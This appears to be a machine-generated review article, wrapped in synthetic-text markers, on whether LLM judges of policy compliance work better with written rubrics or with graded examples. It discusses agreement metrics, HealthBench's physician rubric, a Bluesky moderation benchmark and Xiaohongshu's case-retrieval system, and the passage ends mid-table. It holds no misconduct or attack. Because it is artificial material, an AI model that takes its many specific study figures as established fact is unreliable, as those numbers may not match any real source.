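# Written rubrics versus graded examples for language model judges of policy compliance

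## How a language model judge is told what to look for

A judge model is a language model that scores or classifies an item, such as another model's answer or a user's post. Developers use judge models to compare chatbots, and platforms use them to find posts that break the rules. AI labs use them in training, where the judge's verdicts on a list of criteria can serve as the reward. People used to do this work, and a judge is useful only to the extent that it gives the verdicts people would have given.

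The reasons for replacing human raters with language models are mainly cost and speed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could stand in for human raters. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the 80 questions in the MT-Bench test. Excluding ties, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a person in 85% of cases, and two people picked the same winner in 81%. With ties included, agreement on the first question of each conversation was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people.

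GPT-4 gave one overall verdict in that experiment. G-Eval, another judging method from 2023, had the model score several dimensions of quality separately. Researchers have since moved further towards explicit criteria, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys that shift at length.

Long policies make content moderation harder. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. A judge model's prompt can include all of Meta's policy, which no human moderator can keep in mind for every post, but the model may still apply the rules badly. The alternative is to leave the rules out and show the judge moderators' past decisions.

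### One reply, judged twice

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A bank uses a judge model to check its chat assistant's replies for compliance. A thirty-year-old customer asks where to keep long-term savings, and the assistant replies, "Most people your age do best with a low-cost fund that tracks the world stock market."

Suppose first that the judge has a written policy: "The assistant must not recommend a specific investment. Exception: it may explain general kinds of investment for educational purposes." The judge could pass or fail the reply under this policy. "Do best with" sounds like a recommendation, but the sentence is about other people. A world index fund is narrower than "shares" and broader than a named product, so either the rule or the exception could apply. Defining "specific" would settle this reply, but the bank would next face a dispute over the meaning of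 "educational".

Now suppose that the judge has no policy, only four earlier replies with the verdicts of the bank's compliance team:

- "Buy shares in Northgate Mining while they are cheap." Violation.
- "A bond is a loan that pays interest." Compliant.
- "Put 60% of your savings in shares and the rest in bonds." Violation.
- "An index fund copies a market. A managed fund pays someone to choose." Compliant.

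At least two reasons fit all four verdicts. The team may object to replies that tell the customer what to do, in which case the new reply complies because it gives no order. Or the team may object to any reply that favours one choice over another, which would make the new reply a violation. A single verdict on a reply that favours a choice without giving an order would help the judge decide, but forty more verdicts like the first four would not. An example's value therefore depends heavily on how close it is to the disputed boundary.

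Majumdar and colleagues compare written rubrics to civil law, which relies on codified rules, and graded examples to common law, which relies on earlier rulings. They also divide a moderation policy into labels (what to look for), rationale (why it matters) and details (how far each rule reaches, and its exceptions). The bank's short policy lacks details, and its past decisions don't include a rationale.

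A written policy given to a judge works as a rubric, which Chen and colleagues define as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. They classify rubrics by how finely the criteria divide the judgment. A holistic rubric asks for one overall verdict, an analytic rubric asks for a score on each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements. The bank could turn its policy into an atomic rubric with criteria such as "tells the customer to buy, sell or move money" and "presents one option as better than another". To write those criteria, the bank would have to choose one of the two readings of its past decisions or adopt both. It could also give the judge the criteria and the decisions together.

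### Where the graded examples go

A graded example is an item with the score or verdict that people gave it. Such examples can shape a judge's standard in several ways, and it matters which one was used when comparing results.

The simplest way to use graded examples is to paste the same few into every prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three sample comparisons, one for each possible outcome. The share of cases in which it kept its verdict when the two answers swapped places rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. The longer prompts cost four times as much, and the researchers warned that greater consistency may not mean greater accuracy. GPT-4 wrote the sample verdicts itself, so the experiment tested the effect of examples in general, not the effect of showing the judge human standards.

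A judge can instead receive different examples for each item, retrieved from a bank of past cases. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes one such judge, which scored a chatbot's replies for qualities such as harmfulness and emotionality. Its bank was drawn from 36 human-rated items, and each retrieved example included five people's ratings and their short written reasons. These reasons supply some of the rationale that bare verdicts lack.

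Fine-tuning trains the judge on graded examples before it sees any new item. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used a light form of fine-tuning on small open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Human annotators had rated shopping chatbots' replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The researchers left each model's own parameters unchanged and used 9,615 rated replies to learn only 32 lists of numbers, which they placed before the text of the prompt. They then measured the models' agreement with human ratings on another 1,941 replies using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

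Training with a short rubric beat using the short rubric alone in all 12 combinations of model and quality. On toxicity, it raised the smallest Qwen model's score from -0.754 to 0.735. But the short rubric was a weak baseline. Giving the untrained models the longer guideline that the human annotators had used raised the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on toxicity from -0.398 to 0.757, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from -0.539 to 0.644. On bias and personalization, the longer guideline helped some models and hurt others.

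Some of the early failures were basic mistakes in using the scale. A toxicity score of 5 meant "not toxic", but the Llama model partly used the scale backwards, and reversing its scores raises its alpha from -0.539 to 0.391. The Qwen models crowded their scores at the bottom of the scale. Part of what the 9,615 examples conveyed may therefore have been how to use the scale, which a better-written rubric can convey too.

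Such comparisons also depend on how many examples each judge gets. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), small classifiers trained on human judgments of search results agreed with people at an alpha of 0.81 to 0.88, higher than any prompted language model. The classifiers learned from a set of 256 human judgments, while the prompted models were given at most eight of them. The result favours training when labels are plentiful, but it does not separate the effect of training from the effect of having more labels.

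Score rescaling uses human-scored items without showing them to the judge at all. The judge scores a small set that people have also scored, and a formula then adjusts all its later scores. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) supplies a fixed set of 32 items for this purpose and tests several formulas. One matches the mean and the spread:

adjusted score = human mean + (human spread ÷ judge spread) × (raw score − judge mean)

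Suppose people average 3.0 on the set with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the judge averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A raw 4.6 is one standard deviation above the judge's average, so it becomes 3.0 + 0.8 = 3.8, one standard deviation above the people's average. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches the whole distribution instead, so that the judge's top tenth of scores matches the people's top tenth. This kind of rescaling corrects a judge that scores too high or in too narrow a range. It cannot correct a judge that scores a worse answer above a better one, because the formula never reverses the order of two scores.

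Researchers also combine these methods. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) trained judges on human labels, then added human-rated examples to the prompt.

A reference answer is an unscored model answer that the judge can compare with the item. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. When GPT-4 first solved each problem itself and then saw that solution in its prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The reference supplied the right result but, unlike a graded example, did not show how many points a nearly right answer deserves.

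### Measuring agreement

Most violations are rare. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and found that 2.7% broke the rules. With numbers like that, the plain percentage of matching verdicts is close to useless, as an invented table of 1,000 replies makes clear:

| | People: violation | People: compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 20 | 80 | 100 |
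| Judge: compliant | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The judge and people agree on 20 + 880 = 900 replies, or 90%. Yet the judge misses half of the violations, and four in five of the replies it flags are not violations. A judge that never flagged anything would have a higher agreement rate, 96%.

Precision is the share of replies flagged by the judge that people also label violations, here 20 of 100, or 0.20. Recall is the share of people's labeled violations that the judge flags, here 20 of 40, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.20 × 0.50 ÷ 0.70 = 0.29. F1 leaves out the 880 replies that both the judge and people label compliant. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 for violations and F1 for compliant replies. F1 for compliant replies is 0.95 here, so macro-F1 is 0.62.

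Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each flagged replies at random but at their own usual rate. The judge flags 10% of replies and people flag 4%, so by chance both would flag the same reply 0.4% of the time and both would pass it 86.4% of the time, for a total chance agreement of 86.8%. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.868) ÷ (1 − 0.868) = 0.24, compared with 0 for the judge that never flags.

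Quadratic weighted kappa is the version of kappa for ordered scores, such as essay marks. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so an error of two marks counts four times as much as an error of one. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines Krippendorff's alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Alpha also handles ordered scales, as well as more than two raters and missing ratings. For all of these coefficients, a negative value means less agreement than chance.

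Chance-corrected measures of agreement, such as kappa, can be misleading when nearly every item falls into one category, because chance agreement is then close to observed agreement and a handful of cases can change the score substantially. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports an extreme case in which raters of legal summaries gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was -0.11. A low kappa on a lopsided sample may therefore be due more to the sample than to the judge, so it helps to see the raw counts.

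The choice of measure can also determine which judge ranks higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% are violations. The first has 90% accuracy and finds 57% of the violations, while the second has 85% accuracy and finds 76%. The first scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, and the paper's counts also give it a higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38). Collot and colleagues prefer the second because the average of its success rates on violations and on compliant items is higher. That measure is right for their purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. A platform that especially wants to avoid false accusations could reasonably choose the first judge.

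Some published gaps between raw agreement and kappa also need care because the two figures may treat ties differently. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and report that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the drop to chance agreement, which they put at one third. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out the items that people called ties. A kappa of 0.48 would fit a raw agreement of about 65%, almost exactly what Zheng's team found with ties counted, so most of the drop seems to come from the ties.

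### HealthBench, a rubric built by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the most developed example of judging by rubric alone. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, and each criterion is worth between -10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench to test the AI summaries in Google's search results. It quotes one criterion that adds 7 points, "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and one that subtracts 8, "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose". In that paper's sample, the typical question had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid.

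A grader model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the most points an answer could earn. If a rubric has two criteria worth 7 and 5 points and a third that gives −8 for an error, an answer that meets the first and makes the error gets 7 − 8 = −1 out of a possible 12, or about −8%. The physicians weighed good explanations against dangerous errors when they set the points, so the grader doesn't have to.

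OpenAI checked the grader against physicians and got a macro-F1 of 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, describe the data as 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the physician-graded examples and got 0.707. Physicians compared with one another scored 0.681.

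GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as another physician would. That is a good result but a modest standard, since the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases. The check covers only 34 general criteria, which recur across many conversations, while most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. On accuracy and completeness, the Google summaries met 91% of the general criteria and 43% of the specific ones. Specific criteria may be easier to grade because they name concrete facts, but the published agreement figure doesn't show whether they are.

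Better wording of the criteria would probably not remove much of the physicians' disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between criteria account for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts and differences between physicians for 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% is specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, but this explained only about 3% of the variation.

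Adding up points also favors longer answers, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on medical text, and its HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. After they adjusted for length, the gain shrank from 9.9 points to 4.6.

### Agreement, consistency and transfer

Three questions are relevant to choosing between a rubric and graded examples. The first is how closely the judge's verdicts agree with people's, on a measure that suits the data, and how closely people agree with one another.

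A judge is consistent if it gives the same item the same verdict when only irrelevant things change, such as the wording of an instruction or the order of the examples. The simplest failure is jitter, where the verdict changes when the identical prompt runs again. A judge with little jitter can still be biased. In the study by Norman and colleagues, a small model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across repeated runs. But when it compared pairs of answers, each shown in both orders, it chose the same position about 69% of the time, while an impartial judge would choose it half the time.

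A rubric or a set of examples transfers if it still works with a revised policy, another judge model or a new task. A rubric is text, so anyone can give it to another model. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, for example, had Google's Gemma 4 apply the HealthBench criteria in place of GPT-4.1. Examples in a prompt are just as easy to reuse, but Janusko and colleagues had to train a separate set of numbers for every model and every quality. When the policy changes, an editor can rewrite the affected clause of a rubric. Examples in any form are harder to update, because somebody has to go through the old verdicts and find the ones that are now wrong.

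## Bluesky moderation: the full policy text against past decisions

Bluesky publishes its moderation rules, and a public data stream shows every label its moderation service gives to a post. Researchers can therefore give a judge model either the rules or the past decisions and see which works better. Majumdar and colleagues made this comparison in September 2026 with *ModerationBench*, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts they labelled by hand.

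A labeled post on Bluesky usually stays up, and users can choose to hide posts with that label, get a warning first, or see them as normal. The study covers nine labels. Four are for sexual content (porn, sexual, nudity and sexual-figurative, which is for drawings), two for disturbing content (graphic media and self-harm) and three for hostile speech (rude, intolerant and threat). According to the transparency report Bluesky (2026) published in January, a vendor called Hive scans every image and video, and software turns the results into labels. Human moderators apply the three speech labels.

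### The posts and the human verdicts

| Subset (about 1,000 posts each) | Where the posts came from | Unsafe, according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Random | All public posts, March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across the nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that most resemble the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Verified accounts of organizations such as newspapers and universities | 0% |

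Two of the paper's authors judged each post without the surrounding conversation, and a third settled the disagreements that remained after discussion. Their kappa was high, at 0.813, but it pools all four subsets, including 1,000 safe posts on which nobody disagreed. The human labels are least certain on the random posts, the subset that most resembles everyday moderation. The two annotators initially disagreed on 31 of these posts, more than the 27 they finally called unsafe. If each had flagged about 27 posts, they would have had only 11 or 12 in common, and kappa on the random posts alone would be about 0.41. Discussion settled 21 of the 31 disagreements.

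Scores on the moderated subset don't show which format works better. So many of its posts are unsafe that a judge flagging every post would get an F1 of 0.91, and the leading models scored between 0.91 and 0.93 with either format. The random and near-moderated posts are more informative.

### What each layer of the policy adds

The written policy has the three layers from the previous section. The labels layer is 242 words long, with about one sentence per label. The rationale is Bluesky's 1,574-word *Community Guidelines*, which includes principles such as "Safety First" and "Respect Others". The details are 1,198 words long and, for example, exempt crude language about a situation or an object from the "rude" label.

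Bluesky does not publish the rules that its human moderators follow, so the researchers had to reconstruct the details. For the image labels, they used the language model Claude Sonnet to turn the vendor's documentation, Hive's *Visual Moderation*, into policy points. For the speech labels, they had only a few phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. The reconstructed policy is therefore very detailed for images (men's underwear showing above low-worn trousers counts as "sexual") but sparse for insults, where people disagree most.

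Twelve vision-language models judged the posts with four versions of the policy: labels only, labels with rationale, labels with details, and all three. With labels only, the models flagged far more random posts than people did. Adding the details lowered every model's flagging rate, roughly halving it in the models the researchers highlight, and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding the rationale had a weaker effect. It helped the Qwen models in particular and reduced flagging in most models, but not in Gemma 3 or Mistral. Some models flagged slightly more posts with all three than with labels and details alone.

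The exceptions in the details may well account for much of this effect, since a bare definition of "rude" contains no grounds for allowing a swear word. The experiment added the exceptions and the finer descriptions of violations together, so it can't separate their effects.

Majumdar and colleagues also found that, on the random posts, 95% of the verdicts from Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, and 96% of those from Qwen 3.5 stayed the same across all four versions. Gemma 4's verdicts changed on the other 5%, which is 50 of the 1,000 posts, or about twice the number of unsafe ones. These versions differed in content. A later section covers policies that differ only in wording.

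### A hundred past decisions in place of the details

For the other format, the researchers gave the models posts that Bluesky had already labelled, ten for each of the nine labels, plus ten safe posts. They chose the ten at random, as prototypes, or by similarity to the post under review. A label's prototypes are the posts closest to the average of all posts with that label, as measured by an embedding model, which turns each post into a list of numbers.

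The prompts with past decisions kept the policy's label definitions but dropped its rationale and details because, according to an appendix, long prompts with many images could exceed the models' limits. The prompts in *ModerationPrompts*, a public collection that appears to belong to the study, are arranged the same way. Both formats therefore start with the same 242 words. The experiment compares adding 2,772 more words of policy with adding 100 decided posts, and no model received both.

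Prototypes worked best for most models. The table compares them with the full policy on the random posts. The paper gives only rates, but they closely match whole numbers of posts if the researchers scored 988 posts, of which 24 were unsafe. An appendix gives a human flagging rate of 2.4% for this subset, which matches that count.

| Model | Guidance | Posts flagged | Of these, unsafe | Precision | Recall | F1 |
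|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full policy | 29 | 16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Prototypes | 30 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Full policy | 38 | 16 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Prototypes | 70 | 22 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full policy | 45 | 14 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Prototypes | 77 | 21 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

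The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, caught 16 of the 24 unsafe posts with both the policy and the prototypes, though not necessarily the same 16. Its F1 was 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with prototypes, a difference of one false alarm. A real difference could also go undetected in a sample this small, since the 95% confidence interval for a recall of 16 in 24 runs from about 47% to 82%.

The other two models' F1 scores changed little, but both models flagged many more posts when given prototypes in place of the policy. Gemma 4 caught six more unsafe posts and wrongly flagged 26 more safe ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra caught seven more and wrongly flagged 25 more. The extra recall may be worth having if a moderator reviews each flagged post. It is harder to justify if the label is applied automatically, because Bluesky users wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025, or about 3.9 million a day. At Gemma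 4's error rates, that would mean roughly 86,000 wrong flags a day with the policy and 188,000 with the prototypes.

The near-moderated posts are a better basis for comparison because they include about 340 unsafe ones. The pattern is the same. Gemini's F1 was 0.83 with the policy and 0.84 with prototypes. With prototypes, Gemma 4's recall rose from 0.88 to 0.98 while its precision fell from 0.75 to 0.70. GPT-5.6 Terra's recall rose from 0.86 to 0.95, but its precision fell from 0.72 to 0.63, which lowered its F1 from 0.79 to 0.76.

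Part of Gemma 4's extra flagging may come from judging each post three times. A hundred posts with images did not fit into the open-weight models' prompts, so these models checked each post separately for sexual, graphic and hostile content, and a flag from any check counted. Repeated checks give more chances for a false alarm. But Majumdar and colleagues describe this split only for open-weight models, and GPT-5.6 Terra also flagged far more with examples, so the split is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

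Most other open models did much worse with examples. Qwen 3.5 matched Gemma 4's F1 of 0.52 with the full policy, but with prototypes it flagged 21.8% of the random posts, or about 215. Even if those included all 24 unsafe posts, its F1 would be at most 0.20. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.44 with the policy and, by the same reasoning, at most 0.19 with prototypes. This is the written policy's clearest advantage in the study, because it worked tolerably with many models and the examples worked with only three.

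The paper's comparison with Bluesky's own system needs a correction. It reports an F1 of 0.60 for Gemini, nearly triple Bluesky's 0.22, which corresponds to Bluesky catching 3 of the 24 unsafe posts. A companion audit, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), found that Bluesky caught 6 of 27 in a random sample of 1,000. The two papers' figures for the sample match, so the 12 posts missing from the model comparison, probably videos, seem to include three unsafe ones that Bluesky caught. Including them raises Bluesky's F1 to 0.36. Gemini's would be between about 0.57 and 0.64, depending on how many of the three it would catch and assuming no new false alarms, so its F1 would be roughly 1.7 times Bluesky's.

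### Why the most similar examples did worst

The past decisions most similar to the post being judged were the least useful examples in this experiment. The ten models that could take examples wrongly flagged an average of 13.6% of safe random posts with prototypes, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with similar ones. Gemma 3 flagged more than half of all random posts when it had similar examples. Llama 4 Scout flagged 30.9% of the posts from newspapers, universities and other organizations, where the annotators had found nothing unsafe.

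The label "rude" accounted for 43% of all false alarms when models were given examples. Models labeled 523 safe posts rude with prototypes and 1,247 with similar examples. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the models matched superficial features of words and images.

The way they built the example sets makes that behavior likely. For every post under review, the search returned the ten most similar posts *for each label*. If the post were a harmless complaint about a politician, the judge would receive the ten most similar rude posts, the ten most similar threats and so on, up to 90 violations, and then ten safe posts. Those safe posts came only from organizations' accounts, so they would read like press releases. The examples would include no angry post by an ordinary user that Bluesky had left alone. In terms of the bank example in the previous section, the violations lie on one side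 of the boundary and the safe posts lie far from it on the other.

A search for the nearest past cases regardless of verdict would give the judge mostly permitted posts whenever the new post resembles permitted ones. The Xiaohongshu system in the next section retrieves past cases and counts their verdicts as votes. The Bluesky result is therefore evidence against that experiment's way of filling the prompt, but only weak evidence against retrieval in general.

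### Whose decisions the examples were

The examples came with Bluesky's verdicts, but the researchers scored the models against their own verdicts, and the two often conflict. Singh and colleagues report that annotators judged unsafe all of the posts Bluesky had labeled "porn", but only 66.7% of the "intolerant" posts and 50.9% of the "rude" ones. If the examples were typical, the annotators would have called about five of the ten "rude" precedents in each prompt safe. A judge that followed these precedents would flag similar posts and be scored as wrong. This could explain some of the false alarms for rudeness, although prototypes may be clearer cases than the average post.

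Bluesky's moderators may have been right about these posts. Nearly all posts labeled "rude" are replies, and a moderator can look at the conversation, while the annotators saw each reply alone. The annotators upheld 90.9% of Bluesky's labels on posts that started a conversation and 71.5% on replies, and they often noted that they needed more context. A reply labeled "rude" is a poor precedent when shown alone if the reason for the label is in the post it answers.

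The written policy may also have had an advantage. The annotators, none of whom was a professional moderator, worked from Bluesky's label definitions and, after a pilot round, added their own decision rules for cases such as artistic nudity, figurative threats and political criticism. The policy details in the prompt contain exceptions for hyperbole and harsh political criticism. Members of the same team prepared the policy text and set the standard for grading it, so some agreement between the two is likely. However, Hive's image rules are not the annotators' rules either, so the written policy didn't perfectly match the standard.

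The researchers conclude that the two formats are about equally effective at their best and that written instructions are more practical at scale. The second conclusion is better supported than the first, because Gemini did as well with precedents as with written instructions even though the precedents partly contradicted the answer key. This suggests that better examples could do more. Having the annotators relabel the 90 violations and adding ordinary users' permitted posts would take little work and make the test much fairer. A platform that wants a judge to reproduce its own moderators' decisions would also need an answer key made from those decisions.

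### Agreement between models, and the rules they cite

Majumdar and colleagues measured agreement between models with Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected coefficient that is less distorted by lopsided samples than kappa is. On the moderated posts, where agreement was lowest, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 reached 0.78 with the full policy, and Gemma 4 and Gemini reached 0.82 with prototypes. These are different pairs of models, so the figures don't show that examples produce more agreement. Where the researchers controlled the models' randomness, they used the lowest setting, and they did not measure jitter.

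Switching formats changed verdicts about as much as switching models did. Gemma 4 gave the same label with the policy and with prototypes on 82.4% of the moderated posts. It passed 27 posts with the policy but flagged them with prototypes. Annotators agreed with the policy verdict on 22 of these, mostly mild profanity and political argument. The paper gives no matching count for posts that Gemma 4 flagged with the policy and passed with prototypes, so we can't tell from these results which format was right more often.

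With a written policy, researchers can also ask a judge which rule it applied. After each verdict on the moderated posts, the researchers asked the model for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy, which they had divided into 177 rules. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the rules and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. This is weak evidence that half the policy is useless, because the guidelines include rules on spam, copyright and ban evasion, which none of the nine labels covers, and the rule a model quotes after its verdict may not be what produced the verdict.

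When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 chose the same label, they cited the rules with similar frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.58 when they chose different labels. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 called it safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of "rude" and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions. The bank's savings advice raised the same kind of dispute.

Each model was stricter than the other on some posts. Gemma 4 treated a post in favour of punching Nazis as a threat, while Qwen 3.5 treated it as a political opinion. Qwen 3.5 treated "Kill it with fire!", written about a government, as a threat, while Gemma 4 treated it as hyperbole.

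Two authors reviewed these disputes and chose the better decision in each, but they agreed with each other only weakly (kappa 0.27). In disputes between "rude" and "safe", they agreed only 40% of the time. A longer policy might help with some of these posts, but when two people with the same text disagree this often, much of the remaining error can't be attributed to the judge.

### Models already trained for safety

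Llama Guard 4 is a version of Llama 4 Scout that Meta trained to detect unsafe prompts and chatbot replies according to its own list of harms. With that list, it flagged 114 of the random posts, of which 10 were unsafe, for an F1 of 0.14. Giving it Bluesky's policy instead reduced the flags to 74 and raised the F1 to 0.24. Llama 4 Scout, without the safety training, had an F1 of 0.44 with the Bluesky policy. Training on Meta's standard seems to have made the model harder to steer with a different written policy.

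Shieldstral, a Mistral safety model trained to accept whatever policy the user supplies, failed differently. It caught 23 of the 24 unsafe posts but flagged 338 posts in total, for an F1 of 0.13, while an ordinary Mistral model scored 0.35. The comparison is unfair to Shieldstral because it has 3 billion parameters, while the ordinary model appears to have 24 billion. Shieldstral also answered a separate question for each of ten labels, any of which could flag the post.

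These results are for models trained on other people's standards. The study did not fine-tune a model on Bluesky's own decisions, which would be the natural way to use a stream of millions of labels.

### Cost and speed

Labelling the whole benchmark with the full policy cost $41 for Gemini and $63 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Using prototypes instead cost $113 and $2,001. The cost was about three times as high for Gemini and 32 times as high for GPT-5.6 Terra, which went from under two cents a post to about 50. The paper's introduction gives an increase of about three times for commercial models, which is true only of Gemini. Using similar examples cost even more, $494 for Gemini and $2,553 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

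Gemma 4, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, took about 0.95 seconds per post with the full policy. It was about 6.5 times slower with prototypes and about 16 times slower with similar examples, at 14.7 seconds. Images are the main cause of the slowdown, and the three separate calls add to it. Prototypes are the same for every post, so the system can process them once and reuse the result, while similar examples change each time. The extra policy text slowed Gemma 4 much less. On posts with text and an image, its speed fell from 61 posts a minute with labels only to 49 with the full policy.

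Examples also caused more refusals. Google's service refused 11.4% of the requests on moderated posts when given examples, often because of sexual images, compared with at most 0.7% when given the written policy.

All of these drawbacks were found using prompts with about a hundred posts. The researchers did not test prompts with twenty posts, or use examples only for "rude" and "intolerant", which have the least written detail and mostly text posts.

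## Xiaohongshu moderation: what happens when the policy changes

Bluesky's rules stayed the same throughout that experiment, but platforms often revise theirs. In November 2026, researchers at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also known as RedNote, reported a test of CaseLaw, a system that classifies a post by comparing it with past cases (Lu, Li et al., *Case as Judge*). After a change of policy, CaseLaw's average precision and recall fell by less than two points, and every rival lost more. Written rubrics ought to have coped better, because editing a clause is easier than correcting every past verdict that it affects.

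CaseLaw still depends on a written policy. Moderators apply it when they label the past cases, but no model reads it when a new post arrives.

### How the cases vote

CaseLaw first uses NoteCap, a model trained on 100,000 annotated posts, to turn each post into a short structured text. Its input is the post's words and images, plus a transcript of any speech. NoteCap copies out six to eight suspicious sentences or fragments word for word, because a summary can lose the one sarcastic phrase that makes a post hostile. It then adds a summary of the main claim, a topic, a subtopic and a type of expression, such as "complaint".

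The system uses an embedding of this text to find the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its label only if the new post is at least that similar. The researchers set the thresholds on a separate set of 5,000 posts, weighing the violations each value would catch against the false alarms it would cause. Cases whose hostility is only implied have higher thresholds, so they count only when the new post is a close match.

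The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human moderator.

Suppose the new post is "Six months of dates and not one man has called back. I give up." In this invented example, five cases stand in for the sixteen:

| Past case | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Single for another year. Where are the decent men?" | 0.88 | 0.80 | Yes | Low risk | Safe |
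| "He never wrote back and I still miss him." | 0.84 | 0.82 | Yes | Low risk | Safe |
| "Men only call when they want something." | 0.83 | 0.81 | Yes | Mid risk | Mid risk |
| "Half of humanity never learned manners. Guess which half." | 0.82 | 0.90 | No | Mid risk | Mid risk |
| "How to plan a relaxed first date" | 0.79 | 0.75 | Yes | Safe | Safe |

With the old labels, "low risk" wins with two votes, against one each for "mid risk" and "safe". The platform then exempts posts that only express longing or frustration about finding a partner, and moderators relabel the first two cases. "Safe" now wins by three votes to one. If the moderators had overlooked both cases, the new post would still count as low risk, because the revision can affect its label only through relabelled neighbours.

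### The test

The researchers collected 50,000 public posts about conflict between men and women, a topic on which the platform polices hostility. Over five rounds, twenty expert moderators labeled the posts safe, low risk, mid risk or high risk. In each round, a blind second review covered 10% of the labels, and the moderators redid the work unless agreement exceeded 95%. The researchers used 40,000 posts for training and for the case library, 5,000 for setting thresholds and 5,000 for testing.

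The revised policy adds exemptions for emotional posts without hostility, constructive views on relations between the sexes, legal or safety education that doesn't refer to real events or controversies, and factual accounts of one individual that don't generalize to a whole sex. Exempt posts move to a lower risk level. This changed the labels of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total, while their content stayed the same. The platform's safety experts wrote the four exemptions to simulate a policy change, and they only loosened the rules.

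The researchers compared CaseLaw with five other systems. The first was a general language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with the policy text and no examples. The second used the same model with examples retrieved from CaseLaw's original library, which the researchers deliberately did not update after the policy revision. The third was that model fine-tuned on labelled posts. The fourth was Llama Guard, with its own harm categories mapped to the four levels. The fifth was Class-RAG, which Meta designed to screen prompts for generative AI products (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Class-RAG retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, and a fine-tuned language model uses all four to classify the new item.

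The table averages the published results over the four risk levels. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Precision / recall, old policy | Precision / recall, revised policy | Estimated recall with no adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text alone | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 | 43.2 |
| Llama Guard | 58.8 / 58.8 | 50.3 / 50.1 | 49.8 |
| Retrieved examples, outdated library | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 | 54.2 |
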